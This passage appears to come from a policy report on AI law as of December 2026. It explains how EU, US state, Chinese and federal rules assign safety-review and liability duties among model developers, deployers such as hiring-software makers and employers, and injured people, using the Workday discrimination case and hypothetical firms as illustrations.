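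An open-weight model therefore suits a deployer that has the staff to replace the developer's safeguards. A small firm that chooses one only because it is cheap may take on nearly all the remaining risk with no one assigned to manage it.

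## What the law requires of developers and deployers

Contracts can settle who bears a model's remaining risk only as far as the law allows. Larch, the maker of recruitment software, cannot sign away a rejected applicant's right to sue. The law has done less to change review's position inside a developer. The European Union and two American states now require large developers to assess severe risks and disclose how they manage them, but none gives safety staff a veto over a release. China requires some organisations to have an ethics committee.

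| Law | Who has the main duties | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's AI ethics-review measures | Companies, universities and others that develop AI | Trial version issued in April 2026 |
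| EU rules for high-risk systems | Product makers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Makers and users of automated decision tools | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |
| EU's revised product liability directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |

### The EU Code of Practice

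The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Most of the large American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

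That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the internal organisation of review in more detail than either American state law. Signatories have to assign four responsibilities, and the Code presumes one arrangement to be adequate, which closely resembles the three lines of defence. If Heron's developer followed it, a board committee would oversee risk management, and the heads of research and product would manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, would support and monitor them, and a head of internal audit would tell the board whether the whole process works.

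The executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president, who would not meet this condition if she also monitored the company's risks. OpenAI may have given that role to somebody else. A signatory can also choose a different structure and defend it to the regulator.

Management must make sure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power, but the Code sets no minimum for any of these resources. It also calls for a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of this include enough independence for risk staff to make unbiased assessments, anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report dangers to the authorities. Because these are examples, a company that lacks one has not automatically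 broken its commitment.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, so the rule applies to internal deployment as well as release. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but they normally have to include measurable risk levels. It must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards.

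#### What the regulator receives before a launch

Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the developer's view that the risks are acceptable, name the conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable, and describe how the developer made its decision, including any influence from outside evaluators. If OpenAI's leadership rejected the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, a complete report would presumably mention it.

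The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. With the AI Office's agreement, a developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, so the office may not get the full report until three weeks after customers get the model. The office should see the developer's safety framework earlier, because a signatory has to confirm the framework at least two weeks before the launch and share it within five business days of confirming it. The office does not have to approve either document before the launch.

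### California and New York

SB 53 was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company that trains strong models with less computing power could stay below the computing threshold.

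California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, how it uses outside evaluators, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The law allows the company's reviewers to be purely advisory.

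New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's summary. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

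New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks, which have long had to keep risk managers separate from the people who make the profits. It could perhaps require a similar separation at AI developers, if the act gives it enough authority.

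#### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. They must give directors and officers a summary every quarter.

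The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act also does not list private evaluators among those who can receive protected disclosures. OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher who said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a private evaluator. Those conversations alone would not have qualified for this protection.

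New York's act has no comparable section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. These laws help most when an employee knows about a clear danger or breach. A reviewer who only thinks that a week of testing was too short may have nothing that is reportable under the law.

### China's ethics committees

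China has required ethics committees for some AI research since 2023. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the subjects that need review, including models that can manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger lives. A committee under these general rules has at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and somebody from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, demand changes or reject it, and researchers may not start without its approval.

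CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued trial measures specifically for AI, with an additional expert review for high-risk activities. Organisations can set up a committee to carry out ethics reviews or outsource them. Reviewers have to confirm that the technology will not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

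A company can ignore or dissolve a committee that it created voluntarily. In 2022, Axon, an American maker of police equipment, announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although a majority of its AI ethics board had advised against even a limited trial. Axon paused the project only after most of the board resigned. The Chinese rules would have required a company in the same position to get its committee's approval before starting any work covered by the rules.

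A legal requirement does not make committee members independent, though. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that Chinese institutions remain primarily responsible for reviewing themselves. An employee on the committee still works for the organisation whose project is under review, and an outsourced committee may want to keep that organisation as a client.

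When an American university runs a federally funded experiment on people, its officials may stop the study after the ethics committee has approved it, but they may not approve a study the committee has rejected. A similar rule at an AI developer would let the chief executive cancel a release but not override a refusal. The developer would also need an appeals process, since a committee that loses nothing from a delay can be too cautious.

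### Government tests and the power to stop a release

In the United States, government testing before release is voluntary. President Trump's 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, but it does not require a licence or testing, or allow the government to block a release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government is to use a classified process to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to qualify.

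Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the framework for these tests on 3 August without disclosing its contents or measures. The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what counts as a bad result, or what officials would do about one.

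The centre that tests the models belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reports that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Closer ties with the president could bring the centre money and attention but also make it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses a favoured company.

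The United Kingdom set up its AI Security Institute without legal powers to demand a model or block its release, so the institute depends on developers' cooperation. A foreign government can interfere with that cooperation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to let the US government review new models before the institute tested them. If the launch date stays the same, each day of US review gives the institute one less day for testing before release.

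#### Who can say no

Some governments can block a model's release or restrict it afterwards. China requires providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before launch, which works much like a licence. In the EU, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information about a general-purpose model and access to it, and to have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These powers do not require developers to wait for permission before release.

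European authorities can use older laws too. In March 2023, several months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because of concerns about privacy and the protection of children. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month while it made changes.

In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials approve or reject a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act relies on disclosure instead. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general give a committee of its nonprofit's board the power to halt a release, but they do not bind any other developer.

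Senate negotiators were working on a stronger federal law in September 2026. Their draft would let the government block certain models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should test the models. If the final compromise overrode state AI laws but weakened the new federal power, developers could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

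### How European law divides duties along the chain

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. The information must be enough for those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. It must include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Larch can insist on this information from Heron's developer. But the list does not specifically require bias results for job applications or for each language, so Larch would still have to produce those results itself. Developers of free open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

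The Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. Larch is the "provider" of such a system because it developed the tool and sells it for that purpose. Before selling the tool in the EU, Larch will have to manage the risks, check its data, write technical documentation and assess whether the tool meets the legal requirements. Larch can carry out this assessment itself, but the review is no longer optional.

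Article 25 determines when another company takes on a provider's duties. Rowan, the hotel chain, could become the provider if it put its own name on Larch's tool, substantially modified it, or set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The article also requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs.

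Under Article 26, Rowan's duties as a deployer would include:

- following Larch's instructions for use
- having trained people with enough authority supervise the tool
- monitoring it, and suspending its use if it appears to create a serious risk
- keeping its automatic records for at least six months
- telling applicants that it uses the tool to help decide about them

These duties would make it harder for Rowan to leave the rejections to a manager who has no time to read them. But an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed most high-risk rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment systems among those affected. The delayed rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay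 was partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards that were not ready.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. European privacy law restricts the use of data on applicants' ethnicity, but a company like Larch may now be able to process such data when a bias test requires it, under strict safeguards.

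### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The old law would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes. The new one, SB 26-189, focuses on notice, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

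The law applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job. Rowan will have 30 days to describe the tool's role if it rejects an applicant in Colorado after using Larch's ranking, CFO Dive reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

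Telling an applicant about the ranking may help her discover a mistake she would otherwise have missed. It does not replace testing, because one person cannot see from her own rejection that the tool scores thousands of carers too low. The old law required companies to do more of that work. Federal and state discrimination laws still apply, but they do not require a company to look for the problem beforehand.

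### Who pays when someone is harmed

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the American company Workday and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains Mobley's theory that Workday was the employers' "agent" under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

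In July 2024 the court let that theory proceed. It rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, Maynard Nexsen reports. The collective could include millions of applicants, and the court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*.

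More recently, the judge allowed a disability claim based on indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to ASE, an employers' association. That claim is similar to the carer's case at Rowan, although caring for a relative is not itself a disability. So far the court has ruled mainly on whether Mobley's allegations are strong enough for the case to proceed. It has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

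If Mobley's theory succeeds, a company in Larch's position could be liable alongside the employer. The theory would be harder to extend to Heron's developer, because Rowan never asked that company to choose its receptionists. An applicant suing the developer would probably need a different legal argument.

#### The EU's product liability directive

The EU's revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. If a hospital's software used Heron to summarise patients' notes, and a summary included an invented allergy that led to a harmful treatment, the patient might have a claim against both the software company and Heron's developer.

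Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Both rules help patients who cannot examine how a model was trained. Manufacturers can remain liable for defects caused by their later updates.

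The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover being turned down for a job, so a rejected applicant in Europe has to use discrimination or data protection law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What contracts can shift

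A contract between two companies cannot take away the rights of someone who did not sign it. The product liability directive also invalidates terms that exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The liability cap agreed between the software company and Heron's developer would not limit the hospital patient's claim.

After one company has paid the victim, the contract can determine whether another has to reimburse it. If a court orders the hospital's software supplier to pay for a defect that came from Heron, the liability cap may leave the supplier paying most of the compensation. If the supplier goes bankrupt, a victim who has not been paid can still claim compensation from the developer under the directive, provided she can show that Heron itself was defective.

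American discrimination law gives employers another reason to negotiate early. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work, has no automatic federal right to make others share the cost. Rowan would need Larch to promise reimbursement, though some courts have been reluctant to enforce such promises because they might make employers less careful. Smith, Gambrell & Russell lists disputes over indemnities among the risks of the Workday case.

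Regulatory duties are also hard to transfer. Rowan can pay Larch to monitor the ranking, but Rowan remains responsible as the deployer. Usage rules can still affect who has which duties. Under Article 25, if the original provider of an AI system clearly forbids turning it into a high-risk one, the provider does not have to give its documentation to a customer who does so anyway.

### Companies that write their own rules

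A serious objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that they mostly require companies to follow rules the companies wrote themselves, so a developer that promises little has few obligations. A standard as loose as OpenAI's "sufficiently" would also be hard to enforce in court. The laws could make frameworks worse by giving lawyers a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones.

Supporters can reply that publishing a framework turns a developer's voluntary promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a test named in its framework risked mainly embarrassment. California's attorney general can now seek a penalty for skipping the test, and for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it has to publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so employees, journalists and investors can compare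 the versions.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The group could compare the release with the framework only because the framework was published, but the unclear wording let OpenAI defend its own reading.

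The penalties are also small for the largest developers. A $1 million penalty is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, far less than it could lose by delaying a major model for a week. The EU, by contrast, can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that a developer's own safety framework is too weak even if the developer has followed it fully. To do that well, the office needs specialists who can challenge a developer's tests, and it has to be willing to act against a popular model after its launch.
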